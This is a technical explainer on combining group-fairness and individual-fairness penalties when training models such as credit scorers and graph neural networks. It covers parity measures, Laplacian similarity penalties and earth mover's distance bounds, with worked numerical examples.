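# Training one model with both a group-fairness and an individual-fairness penalty: how the two interact and how to weight them

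## What a model with two fairness penalties is trained to do

A lender might use a machine-learning model to estimate, from an applicant's income, debts and payment history, the probability that the applicant will repay a loan. People who ask whether such a model is fair usually mean either group fairness or individual fairness. Group fairness compares demographic groups, for example by checking whether men and women get loans at the same rate. Individual fairness requires that two applicants who are alike in what matters for a loan get similar treatment. An engineer can train for both by adding two penalties to the quantity that training minimises, one for differences in results between groups and one for differences in results between similar people.

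### How the two aims come apart

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and scores in group A run somewhat higher. With a single cutoff at 0.60, the lender approves 60 people from A and 40 from B. To even this out, it could set the cutoff at 0.65 for A and 0.55 for B and approve 50 from each. But if one applicant from each group has the same income, debts and history, and both score 0.60, only the applicant from B gets the loan. The single cutoff would give both applicants the same answer, but it approves group B a third less often than group A. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) uses the same picture of shared and group-specific cutoffs to introduce its review of the field.

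The pattern also occurs in real systems. In *iFair*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) looked at a search for "Brand Strategist" on the German job site Xing. The top ten results passed a statistical test of gender parity. Yet a man with scores of 139 for work experience and 25 for education ranked fifth, while a woman with 123 and 56 ranked thirtieth.

The opposite failure can be far larger than the 20 points in the lending example. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a population that is one-tenth minority. People fall into a high-credit or a low-credit cluster, and the low-credit cluster holds nine-tenths of the minority and an equal number of people from the majority. An advertiser shows a better loan offer to the high-credit cluster. This treats similar people alike, but the example's numbers imply that the better offer reaches 90% of the majority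 and 10% of the minority.

### Measuring each aim

The group gap is the difference between two groups' average scores or their rates of favourable decisions (here, approvals). When the gap is zero, the model satisfies statistical parity, also called demographic parity.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to parity as a goal. First, a lender can reach parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. Second, when repayment rates differ between groups, parity rules out even a perfect forecast. If 60 of the applicants from A and 40 of those from B would repay, a lender who lent to exactly those people would still have approval rates that differ by 20 points.

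Their alternative, equal opportunity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions among the people in each group whose true outcome is positive. People who would repay get the same chance of a loan in both groups, and the criterion places no requirement on decisions about people who would default. The all-knowing lender meets it by approving 100% of the people in each group who would repay. In practice, the criterion is hard to apply because it depends on repayment data. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) points out that a lender may know the characteristics of many applicants but the repayment record of relatively few.

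Individual fairness needs a statement of who is similar to whom. Dwork and colleagues assumed a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, specific to the task, and turned the principle that similar people be treated similarly into a Lipschitz condition: two people's outputs may differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. For a model f that returns a score, this reads

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y) for every pair x, y.

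With L = 2, two applicants at distance 0.05 may get scores at most 0.10 apart. The condition hardly restricts the scores of people who are far apart. Dwork and colleagues in effect set L to 1 and included any scaling in the distance measure, while later authors write L explicitly.

Any hard cutoff conflicts with this rule. A cutoff of 0.6, for example, gives opposite decisions to applicants scoring 0.599 and 0.601. Dwork and colleagues avoided this by having the classifier return a probability for each outcome, then drawing the decision at random from those probabilities.

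Many training methods replace the distance with a similarity matrix, a table of how alike each pair of people is for the task. A high entry means the two people are very similar, and a pair with a zero entry adds nothing to the penalty. For 10,000 applicants, the table has 100 million entries. In *FairExpand*, Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025) consider a complete table often unrealistic, because it takes a lot of computation and expert judgements of similarity can be expensive. In this report, individual disparity means how differently a model treats people counted as similar, by whatever measure is stated.

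### The training objective

Benítez-Peña and colleagues give the typical form of the joint objective. In the notation used from here on, training minimises

total loss = prediction loss + λG × group penalty + λI × individual penalty,

where the weights λG and λI are numbers, zero or above, that the engineer picks in advance.

Training usually proceeds by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly makes the small change to the model's parameters that would reduce the total loss fastest. The prediction loss pulls each applicant's score towards what that applicant did, 1 for repaying and 0 for defaulting. The group penalty grows with the group gap, so it pulls the two groups' averages together. (An equal-opportunity version does this only for people who repaid.) Because it depends on averages, it doesn't determine whose scores change. The individual penalty grows when similar people get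 different outputs, so it pulls their scores together, whether or not they repaid. All the scores depend on the same parameters, so a step that reduces one term will usually change the other two.

Both penalties would be zero if the model gave every applicant the same score, because there would be no gap between groups and no pair of applicants treated differently. Those scores would be useless, but only the prediction loss penalizes them.

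An invented example shows how the weights decide between two models. Model P has a prediction loss of 0.40, a group penalty of 0.20 and an individual penalty of 0.02. Model Q has a prediction loss of 0.43, a group penalty of 0.05 and an individual penalty of 0.06.

| λG | λI | Total loss, P | Total loss, Q | Training prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.430 | P |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.502 | 0.461 | Q |
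| 0.5 | 2 | 0.540 | 0.575 | P |

The last row again has the model with the wide group gap, even though λG hasn't changed, because neither weight has a fixed effect of its own.

Setting a weight to zero removes its penalty from the sum but does not hold the corresponding disparity at zero or any other level. If both weights are zero, the lender trains the model on the prediction loss alone. If only λI is zero, individual disparity is whatever results from minimizing the prediction loss and the weighted group penalty.

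### Penalties, constraints and later adjustment

With a hard constraint, the lender instead states a level, such as a gap of at most two points, and looks for the most accurate model that meets it. Dwork and colleagues treated the Lipschitz condition as a hard constraint, minimising expected loss among classifiers that satisfied it for every pair.

A weight instead sets how much a penalty counts relative to prediction loss. At λG = 0.5, one unit of group penalty counts as much as half a unit of prediction loss, and the lender finds out what gap this produces only after training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe how much computation it can take to find the weight that produces a desired level. In their example, which concerns the size of a neural network rather than fairness, hitting a target of 50% took seven full training runs. They also worry about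 accountability, since a developer who lowers a weight relaxes the requirement while appearing only to tune the model. They accept penalties for soft preferences and for one objective among several. It therefore seems right for a lender with a legal ceiling on its gap to use a constraint, and reasonable for one weighing two kinds of fairness against accuracy to use penalties.

The lender could also leave training unchanged and adjust the finished scores. Hardt and colleagues proposed this for equal opportunity, with a separate cutoff for each group, much like the 0.65 and 0.55 above. The method takes little compute and works on any score, but the lender must use each applicant's group when making the decision. This is a legal problem in the United States, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lending decisions based on race or sex. Fallah and colleagues note that the Act is also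 commonly read as barring different models for different groups.

A group penalty needs group labels in the training data, but the trained model doesn't need them as an input. If they are left out of the inputs, two applicants with identical inputs get the same score, however large λG is. Applicants with nearly identical inputs can still get different scores, because the model can separate them using a feature that correlates with group membership, such as postcode.

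### Frontiers and graphs

The lender can train repeatedly with different weights to get a set of models to choose from. The ones worth considering lie on the accuracy–fairness frontier, where neither accuracy nor any fairness measure can improve without another getting worse. Fallah and colleagues study a version of this frontier in which fairness means a small difference between the groups' prediction errors. Under mild conditions, varying a single weight from 0 to 1 traces that entire frontier. With two fairness measures alongside accuracy, the frontier is a surface.

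A lender may be unable to reach parts of that surface for two reasons. Ramirez and colleagues show that in non-convex problems, which include nearly all neural networks, no choice of fixed weights can reach some of the best trade-offs. Fallah and colleagues find that a model fitted to a finite sample falls short of its intended point on the frontier, and that the shortfall can raise one group's error while lowering the other's.

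Some of the work on joint penalties concerns graph neural networks. A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, here applicants and the connections among them. A graph neural network computes each person's output from their own features and those of the people they are linked to, usually in several rounds, so that information also arrives from neighbours of neighbours. Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, list credit scoring among the uses. They also explain that group gaps are a particular worry because people often link to others of their own race, sex or age, and mixing in the neighbours' features then makes each person's representation reflect the group more strongly. The links are separate from the similarity matrix, even when an engineer derives one from the other. The model uses the links to compute scores, and the individual penalty uses the matrix to compare those scores.

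### Where the joint objective came from

By around 2011, researchers were adding a single group-fairness penalty to ordinary classifiers. Dwork and colleagues formulated individual fairness as a Lipschitz condition and worked out when that condition implies statistical parity. But their framework took the distance between people as given, and it assigned outcomes to a fixed set of people, with no procedure for anyone outside that set.

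Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, tried to fix both problems, with Dwork among the authors. Their method describes each person as a mixture of a few prototypes, artificial reference points whose positions the training adjusts, and predicts from the mixture. The loss is

L = Az·Lz + Ax·Lx + Ay·Ly.

Here Ly is the prediction loss. Lz is a group penalty that sums, over the prototypes, the gap between the two groups' average probabilities of being assigned to each one. Lx is the error in reconstructing people's original features from their mixtures. No term compares pairs of people. The method encourages individual fairness indirectly, because nearby people get similar mixtures and Lx penalizes discarding their features. This holds mainly within a group, since the method can weigh features differently for each group.

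Zemel and colleagues fixed the weight Ax at 0.01, tried values from 0.1 to 10 for the other two weights, and also tried Az = 0. They then picked settings by the smallest group gap, or by accuracy minus the gap, without considering individual fairness. They measured individual fairness afterwards, as the agreement between each person's prediction and those of the person's nearest neighbours, and their method did better than three alternatives on credit, income and hospital data. That is encouraging, but they reported this agreement only for the settings with the smallest gap, so we can't tell from this comparison how raising Az affected individual fairness.

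Lahoti and colleagues later interpreted Lx as a stand-in for individual fairness, argued that three aims were too many for the learning to reconcile, and dropped the group term. Other later work kept both fairness aims and gave each its own penalty. By 2026, Benítez-Peña and colleagues found that penalties in the training loss were the most common approach among methods that handle both kinds of fairness, but that there was little guidance on how to set the weights.

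Anyone who uses the joint objective therefore faces two questions. The first is how individual disparity changes as λG increases. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) warns that, with few groups and very unequal results inside each, shrinking the difference between groups can change overall unfairness "in unpredictable ways". Benítez-Peña and colleagues write that improving one kind of fairness often harms the other, but they also mention settings where both improve. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, attributes the apparent conflict to blunt use of the measures. The second question is how much each weight reduces accuracy alone, and whether the reductions add up when a lender raises both.

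## Choosing the group penalty and the individual penalty

The joint objective does not specify a formula for either penalty. Each formula in use misses some disparities, which training can leave unchanged or even widen.

### Penalties on average scores

The simplest group penalty is the squared gap between the groups' average scores:

group penalty = (average score in A − average score in B)².

If the two groups' averages are 0.62 and 0.48, the gap is 0.14 and the penalty is its square, 0.0196. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) describes a version of this penalty for neural networks with outputs between 0 and 1. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (2023) instead uses the absolute gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. Any set of decisions that gives the groups equal rates minimises that penalty.

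Approval rates are awkward to train on directly. A small change in the model's parameters usually moves nobody across the cutoff, so the rates stay the same and gradient descent has nothing to follow. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, ran into this problem with the "80% rule", a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission under which one group's rate of favourable decisions should be at least 80% of the other's. As a substitute they used the covariance between group membership and each person's signed distance from the decision boundary:

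(1/N) × Σ (gᵢ − ḡ) × dᵢ.

Here gᵢ is 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, ḡ is the share of people in A, and dᵢ is positive for approved applicants and negative for refused ones. This expression is easy to optimise for a linear classifier. Zafar and colleagues imposed it as a constraint and noted that it can instead be added to the loss as a penalty.

The covariance equals the difference between the groups' average distances multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the share of applicants in group A. That factor is 0.25 for two equal groups and 0.09 when one group is a tenth of the population. If the penalty is the squared covariance, the same gap therefore produces a penalty nearly eight times smaller in the second case, and a λG that worked on balanced data may be far too weak.

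A covariance of zero doesn't guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose group A has three applicants at distance +1 from the decision boundary and one at −3, and group B has three at −1 and one at +3. Both groups' average distance is zero, so the covariance is zero, but the lender approves 75% of A and 25% of B. Equal approval rates can also leave the covariance far from zero if approved applicants in one group lie much further from the boundary than those in the other. This contradicts Zafar and colleagues' statement that equal approval rates bring the covariance close to zero in a large sample.

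Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, found two more weaknesses in the covariance condition. Adding the same constant to everyone's score leaves the covariance unchanged but can change the approval gap a great deal. A flexible model can also satisfy the condition by making large changes to the scores of a few selected people. On 1,000 training examples from Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income from US census records, tightening the fairness setting narrowed the approval gap for simpler models but had no effect on it for complex ones. They tested a kernel classifier rather than a neural network, but I see no reason why the same mechanism wouldn't affect neural networks.

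### Equal averages, unequal scores

Penalties on averages also miss differences in how scores spread. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.1 and half scores 0.9. The averages are equal, so the squared gap between them and the covariance between score and group are both zero. With a cutoff at 0.6, the lender approves nobody from A and half of B. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) calls demographic fairness "weak" when the average scores are equal and "strong" when scores are statistically independent of the group. The strong form implies the weak one, but not the reverse. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) adopts the strong form for this reason.

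An early remedy, in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017), also limits the difference between the variances of the two groups' scores. In the example the variances are 0 and 0.16, so the limit would rule out this case. But the limit makes the training problem much harder to solve, and a standard approximation did not consistently change either fairness or accuracy.

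More recent penalties compare the full distributions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, use

D(p, q) = −log [ (∫pq)² / (∫p² × ∫q²) ],

where p and q are the distributions of scores in the two groups. D is zero only when the distributions are identical. In practice the program estimates it by smoothing each group's scores with a kernel, a small bump around each score. With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.2, the example above gives a penalty of about 3.3 where the squared gap gave zero. Liu and colleagues report smaller group gaps on four tabular datasets and one image dataset, with competitive accuracy. The estimate does compare every pair of scores, which gets expensive for large samples. It also demands more of the model than equal averages do, and a lender has to decide whether it wants that. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) makes a similar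 point about penalties for partial parity, arguing that they reflect different approaches to fairness and are more than a numerical convenience.

An engineer can also penalize group information before it reaches the score. A neural network turns an applicant's features into an internal representation, a list of numbers from which its last layer computes the score. The engineer trains a second model, called an adversary, to predict the applicant's group from that list. The main model's training loss includes a penalty that rises as the adversary's predictions improve. Training alternates between the two models, so the adversary keeps adapting to the changing representation.

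If the representation contained no group information at all, the scores would have the same distribution in both groups, and every cutoff would give equal approval rates. But the penalty applies only to group information that this adversary can detect. A small adversary may do no better than chance on a representation from which a larger one could recover the group. The penalty can also reduce accuracy, because it makes a feature that predicts both group and repayment harder to use.

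### Comparing similar people pair by pair

None of these group penalties depends on how similar people are to each other. The most common individual penalty in the work on graphs, the Laplacian penalty, multiplies the squared difference between two people's outputs by their similarity and adds up the results over all pairs.

Take three applicants, Ana, Ben and Carla, with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Ana and Ben have similarity 1, Ben and Carla have similarity 0.5, and Ana and Carla have similarity 0. Counting each pair once, the penalty is

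1 × (0.6 − 0.5)² + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3)² + 0 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.01 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.03.

The matrix form gives the same number. First add up each person's similarities to the others, which gives 1 for Ana, 1.5 for Ben and 0.5 for Carla. Put these totals on the diagonal of a table, and the negative of each pair's similarity everywhere else. The result is the Laplacian matrix L:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
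|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Carla | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying L by the column of scores Z gives 0.1 for Ana, 0 for Ben and −0.1 for Carla. Multiplying each of these by that person's score and adding the results gives ZᵀLZ = 0.06 + 0 − 0.03 = 0.03. The entries of LZ also show which way the penalty pushes each score. It pushes Ana's down and Carla's up, and doesn't push Ben's either way because the pulls from his two neighbours cancel.

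Many models return several numbers per person, such as a representation or a probability for each class. Z then has one row per person and one column per output. The diagonal of the square matrix ZᵀLZ contains each column's penalty, and the trace, Tr, is their sum. If the lender's model returned the probability of default as a second output, that column would also contribute 0.03, and Tr(ZᵀLZ) would be 0.06.

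Conventions differ by a factor of two. *Bridging the Fairness Divide* (2024) sums over all ordered pairs, so that Ana–Ben and Ben–Ana both count, and halves the result to get the trace. *SaGIF* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the full sum and equates it with twice the trace. Salganik and colleagues equate the full sum with the trace, which omits the factor of two. Anyone copying a λI from one of these papers should check which sum the code computes.

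*Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning* (Djiberou Mahamadou, Goetz and Altman, 2024) describes minimising the Laplacian penalty as equivalent to satisfying the Lipschitz condition. That seems too strong for a penalty with a finite weight, because the Lipschitz condition limits the difference in predictions for every pair, while the penalty limits only the total of the squared differences. If 10,000 equally similar pairs each differ by 0.01, the total is 1.0, and another such pair that differs by 0.3 adds only 0.09.

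### Comparing each person with the neighbours

Another kind of individual penalty compares a person's score with the average score of the most similar people. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, weight that average by similarity, subtract it from the person's own score, and penalise the mean of the squared differences. This is useful in practice because the lender gets a number for each applicant and can look up who received an odd score, whereas the pairwise penalty only identifies odd pairs.

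The drawback is that a person's differences from their neighbours can cancel out. Ben's neighbours have a weighted average score of (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.5, the same as his own, so he adds nothing to this penalty even though he differs from both Ana and Carla. Zhao and Ng prove that if every neighbouring pair satisfies the Lipschitz condition, every person's difference from the neighbourhood average is also small, but that small differences from the average don't guarantee that the pairs are close.

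On Adult, the choice between the Laplacian penalty and Zhao and Ng's penalty made little difference to accuracy. Zhao and Ng set the weights so that about 18% of people had predictions more than 0.005 away from their neighbourhood average. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, was then 73.5% with the Laplacian penalty and 73.5% to 73.7% with two versions of their own. In their regression experiments, the Laplacian penalty often reduced accuracy more. Raising the weight on their own penalty also shrank the direct differences between similar pairs, so cancellation within the neighbourhood average did not undo the penalty's effect.

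Researchers also use "consistency" for measures they compute after training, and these do not all flag the same people. Zhao and Ng checked their models with a version that uses yes-or-no decisions and a fixed number of nearest neighbours. As they strengthened the penalty, average consistency rose from 0.89 to 0.95 on Adult and from 0.88 to 0.99 on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. But for many of the COMPAS models, there was almost no correlation between the people this measure flagged and those the score-based measure flagged.

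Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues examined another version, which swaps an applicant's recorded sex or age group and checks whether the prediction stays the same. On 1,000 German credit applications, an ordinary logistic regression scored as well on some of these swaps as models with a Laplacian penalty, so a high score is weak evidence that the penalty had any effect.

Inequality measures assign each person a benefit, for instance by whether the decision was better or worse than their actual outcome warranted, and then quantify how unevenly that benefit is spread over the whole population. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* uses such an index, which splits into a between-group and a within-group part. The index can disagree with a Laplacian penalty. Suppose a lender wrongly approves one applicant and wrongly refuses another who has nothing in common with the first.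 The index rises, but a Laplacian penalty with zero similarity for that pair does not. If two applicants are nearly identical and the lender approves the one who will repay and refuses the one who will default, both get what their outcomes warranted. The index then records no inequality between them, but the Laplacian penalty is large.

### How the pairwise penalty relates to the group gap

The two kinds of penalty overlap when the pairs run across groups. Draw one applicant at random from each group, with scores a and b, and write μA and μB for the group averages. The difference between the two scores has three parts:

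a − b = (μA − μB) + (a − μA) − (b − μB).

Now square both sides and average over all such pairs. The squares of the three parts become the squared group gap and the variance within each group. The products of different parts average to zero, because deviations from a group's own average cancel out and the two draws are independent. What remains is

average of (a − b)² = (μA − μB)² + Var(A) + Var(B).

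As a check, suppose group A has scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and group B has scores of 0.5 and 0.3. The squared gap between the group means plus the two variances is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.11. The four cross-group pairs have squared differences of 0.09, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.09, which also average 0.11.

A penalty on all cross-group pairs is therefore always at least the squared group gap, so lowering it far enough must narrow the gap. But it also penalizes ordinary variation within each group. If the lender lowers every score in A by 0.15 and raises every score in B by 0.15, the gap closes but the penalty is still 0.02. The lender can then lower it further only by drawing the scores within each group closer together, even where they reflect real differences in the chance of repayment.

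This result depends on all cross-group pairs counting equally. If the engineer instead matches each person in A with one person in B, the average has an extra term, −2 × Cov(a, b), which is large when the matched people rank similarly within their groups. Pairing 0.8 with 0.5 and 0.6 with 0.3 gives an average of 0.09, which is just the squared gap, so the penalty no longer penalizes the spread within groups. Berk and colleagues, in their work on regression, weight cross-group pairs by how close the two people's true outcomes are.

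Similarity based on features usually gives some people far more weight than others, which removes even the lower limit. In Dwork and colleagues' two-cluster credit example, the Laplacian penalty is zero if people in different clusters have zero similarity, despite the 80-point gap between the groups.

### Shrinking the outputs

Multiplying every output by c multiplies the differences between outputs by c and the Laplacian penalty by c². For example, halving Ana, Ben and Carla's scores to 0.3, 0.25 and 0.15 reduces the penalty from 0.03 to 0.0075, but the ranking is the same, and a lender that approves the top two would make the same decisions. The squared gap in average scores also falls to a quarter of its value.

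If the penalty applies to predicted probabilities, the prediction loss discourages the model from shrinking them to reduce the penalty, because halved probabilities are usually poor forecasts. The prediction loss is less of a safeguard when the penalty applies to an internal representation. The network can make the representation ten times smaller and the weights of its last layer ten times larger, which reduces the penalty by a factor of 100 without changing the predictions.

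Raw values are therefore hard to compare between methods. Salganik and colleagues tested several methods on Coauthor, a network of researchers, and measured accuracy by the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1. A standard graph neural network had an F1 of 0.92 and a raw Laplacian total of about 32,600. A method designed to improve individual fairness had an F1 of 0.91 and a total of about 658,000. The second method may have treated similar people less alike, but a difference in the scale of the representations could also produce the same totals.

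Dividing the penalty by the overall variance of the outputs cancels c². It also cancels in the individual-fairness ratio, since it appears in both groups' disparities. Another option is to compare rankings. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (2022), a survey, describes a method that ranks the people most similar to each person, once by the similarity matrix and once by the model's outputs, and checks whether the two rankings agree. Multiplying all outputs by a positive constant doesn't change the second ranking.

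The raw total also grows with the sample, because doubling the number of applicants roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Dividing by the sum of all similarities gives an average that is comparable across datasets of different sizes.

### Where similarity comes from

The similarity between two people is usually computed from their features. Zhao and Ng set it to exp(−γ × squared distance) if the two are within a threshold distance, and zero otherwise, where γ sets how fast similarity fades with distance. If the threshold is too small, many people have no neighbours. Their individual disparity is then zero by construction, which looks like perfect fairness, so Zhao and Ng recommend reporting how many people have a neighbour. If the threshold is too large, it links people who aren't meaningfully alike.

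Feature distance assumes that a feature means the same thing in every group. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) gives the example of the SAT, a US admissions test. Applicants can retake it for a fee and report only their best score, so two applicants with equal scores may have had very unequal chances to raise them.

In a graph, similarity can come from the links instead, for example from how many contacts two people share. This assumes that people with similar connections deserve similar outcomes. Zhu and colleagues compared the two sources on three academic networks by listing each node's ten most similar nodes, once by features and once by links. For most nodes, the two lists overlapped little. Individual fairness was also worse for those nodes, whichever source the researchers used to measure it. They recommend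 combining both sources in one similarity matrix.

Links can also spread the penalty unevenly. *GFLC* (2025), which uses a Laplacian term to find training labels that may need correcting, notes that minority nodes tend to have more links across groups. Such a node differs from its neighbours more often, so it receives a higher penalty than a majority node inside a homogeneous cluster.

### Asking who is equally deserving

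Lahoti and colleagues used human judgements to determine which people are similar. They argued that people can't quantify how alike two applicants are, but can often say whether the two are equally deserving. Each pair judged equally deserving is linked in a "fairness graph". When people from different groups are hard to compare, a judge can rank each group separately, and the method links people in the same quantile, such as the top tenth of each group.

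Their method, pairwise fair representations, gives each person a shorter list of numbers, computed as weighted sums of the original features. It chooses the weights to minimise

(1 − γ) × Laplacian penalty on feature neighbours + γ × Laplacian penalty on the fairness graph,

where γ, now a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. A further condition fixes the scale of the feature weights and keeps the method from mapping everyone to the same point. An ordinary logistic regression then makes predictions from the new representation. The method needs judgements only for some of the training data, and none for new applicants.

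In one test, Lahoti and colleagues predicted which of 1,993 US communities were violent. They collected residents' safety ratings, from one to five stars, for about 1,500 of the communities and linked those with matching ratings. Only their method made predictions more consistent between linked communities than using the original features did. It also made the rates of positive predictions nearly equal for majority-white and other communities, without any group penalty. However, it lost some accuracy and its predictions became less consistent between communities with similar features, so individual fairness improved only when similarity was defined by the safety ratings.

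The loss of accuracy isn't surprising, because 35% of majority-white communities and 86% of the others were labelled violent in the data. To make positive predictions at nearly equal rates for the two groups, the model had to contradict many of those labels. The ratings may also have been biased, since residents tend to view their own neighbourhood favourably, as Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge.

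For COMPAS, their second real dataset, they used no new human judgements. They ranked African-American defendants and all others separately by a commercial algorithm's risk scores, then linked people in the same quantile. This treats the highest-scoring tenth of each group as equally deserving, whatever their actual risk, so minimizing the penalty pushes the two groups' score distributions together. The nearly equal rates were therefore largely a result of how the graph was constructed.

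Work since 2024 has mostly kept the Laplacian penalty and changed how the similarities are supplied to it. Salganik and colleagues start from a limited set of known similar pairs, as a lender might get from a few expert reviews. They train a graph neural network with a Laplacian penalty on those pairs, use a second model to predict more similar pairs, add the most likely ones and some random ones, and train again. On Coauthor, the penalty on the known pairs alone cut the raw total from about 32,600 to 8,000, and F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The full procedure cut the total to about 2,800, with an F1 of 0.78. Pairwise fair representations, which they also tested and which does not use the network's links, had an F1 of 0.46 on the same data.

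The random pairs call for some caution. The average squared difference between the scores of two people drawn at random is twice the variance of all the scores, so penalising it pushes everyone's score towards one value, whether or not the people are alike. Without random pairs, the procedure gave a raw total of about 5,100 on Coauthor and an F1 of 0.82. Adding them lowered both, as expected, although the margins of error for F1 overlap.

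## Checking before training whether the two aims conflict

An engineer can estimate how much the two penalties will conflict before training a model. The estimate requires the applicants' features, their group labels and the distance d that defines how similar two applicants are, but not repayment records.

### Measuring how far apart the groups are

If we picture each group as a pile of earth spread over the possible feature values, the earth mover's distance is the least average distance the earth must move to turn one pile into the other.

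Suppose each group has three applicants, and d is the difference between two applicants' positions on a credit scale from 0 to 1. Group A's applicants are at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and group B's are at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. On a single scale, matching people in order always minimizes the average distance, so 0.9 goes with 0.6, 0.7 with 0.5, and 0.5 with 0.4. These distances are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the earth mover's distance is their average, 0.2. When the groups differ in size, fractions of one person can be matched to different people in the other group.

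Dwork and colleagues proved that this distance limits the group gap of any model that satisfies their Lipschitz condition. Within each matched pair, the two scores differ by at most L times the distance between the two people. Averaged over all the pairs, A's score minus B's is exactly the gap in average scores. Therefore

group gap ≤ L × earth mover's distance.

Any matching gives a valid limit, and the one with the smallest average distance between matched people gives the lowest. With L = 1, the gap in the example is at most 0.2. A model that uses each person's position as the score reaches that limit, with averages of 0.7 and 0.5. Dwork and colleagues showed that when L = 1 and no two people are more than 1 apart, some model always reaches the lowest limit.

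If the earth mover's distance is 0.02 and L is 2, individual fairness limits the gap between the groups to four percentage points, and the lender may not need a group penalty. This limit applies to average scores, or to approval rates if the lender approves each applicant at random with a probability equal to their score. It doesn't apply if the lender uses a hard cutoff, and training with a finite weight on the individual penalty doesn't guarantee it either. If the matched pairs in a trained model exceed their allowed differences by 0.03 on average, the limit on the gap rises by three percentage points.

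### When the distance is large

A large earth mover's distance shows how wide the gap could be, but the actual gap may be much smaller. For example, a constant score satisfies both the Lipschitz condition and statistical parity however far apart the groups are. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, therefore go too far in concluding that the two kinds of fairness can't both hold if the groups' features are very different.

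What a large distance can do is make the two aims expensive in accuracy. In Dwork and colleagues' credit example, the high-credit cluster holds 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority. Set the distance to 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters. Turning one group into the other means moving 80% of it across, so the earth mover's distance is 0.8. Now let p be the chance of the better loan offer in the high-credit cluster and q the chance in the low-credit cluster. The group gap is

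(0.9p + 0.1q) − (0.1p + 0.9q) = 0.8 × (p − q).

Parity requires p = q, so everyone gets the better offer with the same probability and the advertiser can't use credit history at all.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues suggest that Lipschitz-like constraints can reduce group gaps when the groups "occupy well-separated regions of the feature space". The theorem gives reason to doubt this, because the permitted gap grows with the separation. A very small L would still narrow the gap, but only by drawing everyone's scores towards one value. With L = 0.1, no two people in the credit example could have scores more than 0.1 apart. They also suggest that such constraints help when the gap comes from local inconsistencies, which fits the theorem better. If similar people in different groups currently get different scores, bringing those scores together can narrow the gap.

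Separation does help, because it lets each group's scores shift without giving similar people very different scores. Suppose group A's positions run from 0.6 to 0.8, group B's run from 0.2 to 0.4 with the same shape, and each person's score equals their position. The gap between the groups' average scores is 0.4. Lowering every score in A by 0.2 and raising every score in B by 0.2 closes it. The two nearest people from different groups, at positions 0.6 and 0.4, now score 0.4 and 0.6, so their scores are still 0.2 apart. Every other pair also satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 1. The two fairness aims are therefore compatible here, though the change will probably reduce accuracy because those two people have swapped scores.

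In the credit example, by contrast, each cluster contains people from both groups. The aims conflict most when the groups are far apart on average but still have many members who resemble each other. An engineer should therefore check both the earth mover's distance and the total similarity between people in different groups. If that total is near zero, the individual penalty hardly changes when one group is shifted relative to the other.

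### Dropping the comparison across groups

If the lender insists on parity, Dwork and colleagues propose keeping the Lipschitz condition within each group and dropping it for pairs from different groups. They see this as the essence of preferential treatment and add that distances between groups may be less reliable than distances within them.

Their procedure first gives each member of group B a set of probabilities over the members of group A. Together, these probabilities must cover A evenly, and similar members of B must have similar probabilities. Among the assignments that meet both conditions, the procedure chooses one with the least average distance between the people it links. It then finds the best treatment of group A under the Lipschitz condition, using a loss that also counts the effect on B. Each member of B gets an average of the treatments in A, weighted by that member's probabilities.

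Suppose that, of the same six applicants, those in A receive scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. One optimal assignment matches the applicant from B at position 0.6 to these three people with probabilities of 0.23, 0.33 and 0.43, which gives that applicant a score of 0.74. The applicants from B at 0.5 and 0.4 get 0.70 and 0.66. Both groups now average 0.70, and applicants in B who are 0.1 apart have scores only 0.04 apart. But the applicant from A at position 0.5 scores 0.50, while the one from B at the same position scores 0.70. The scores in B are also bunched together, because the rule about similar probabilities limits how much they can differ.

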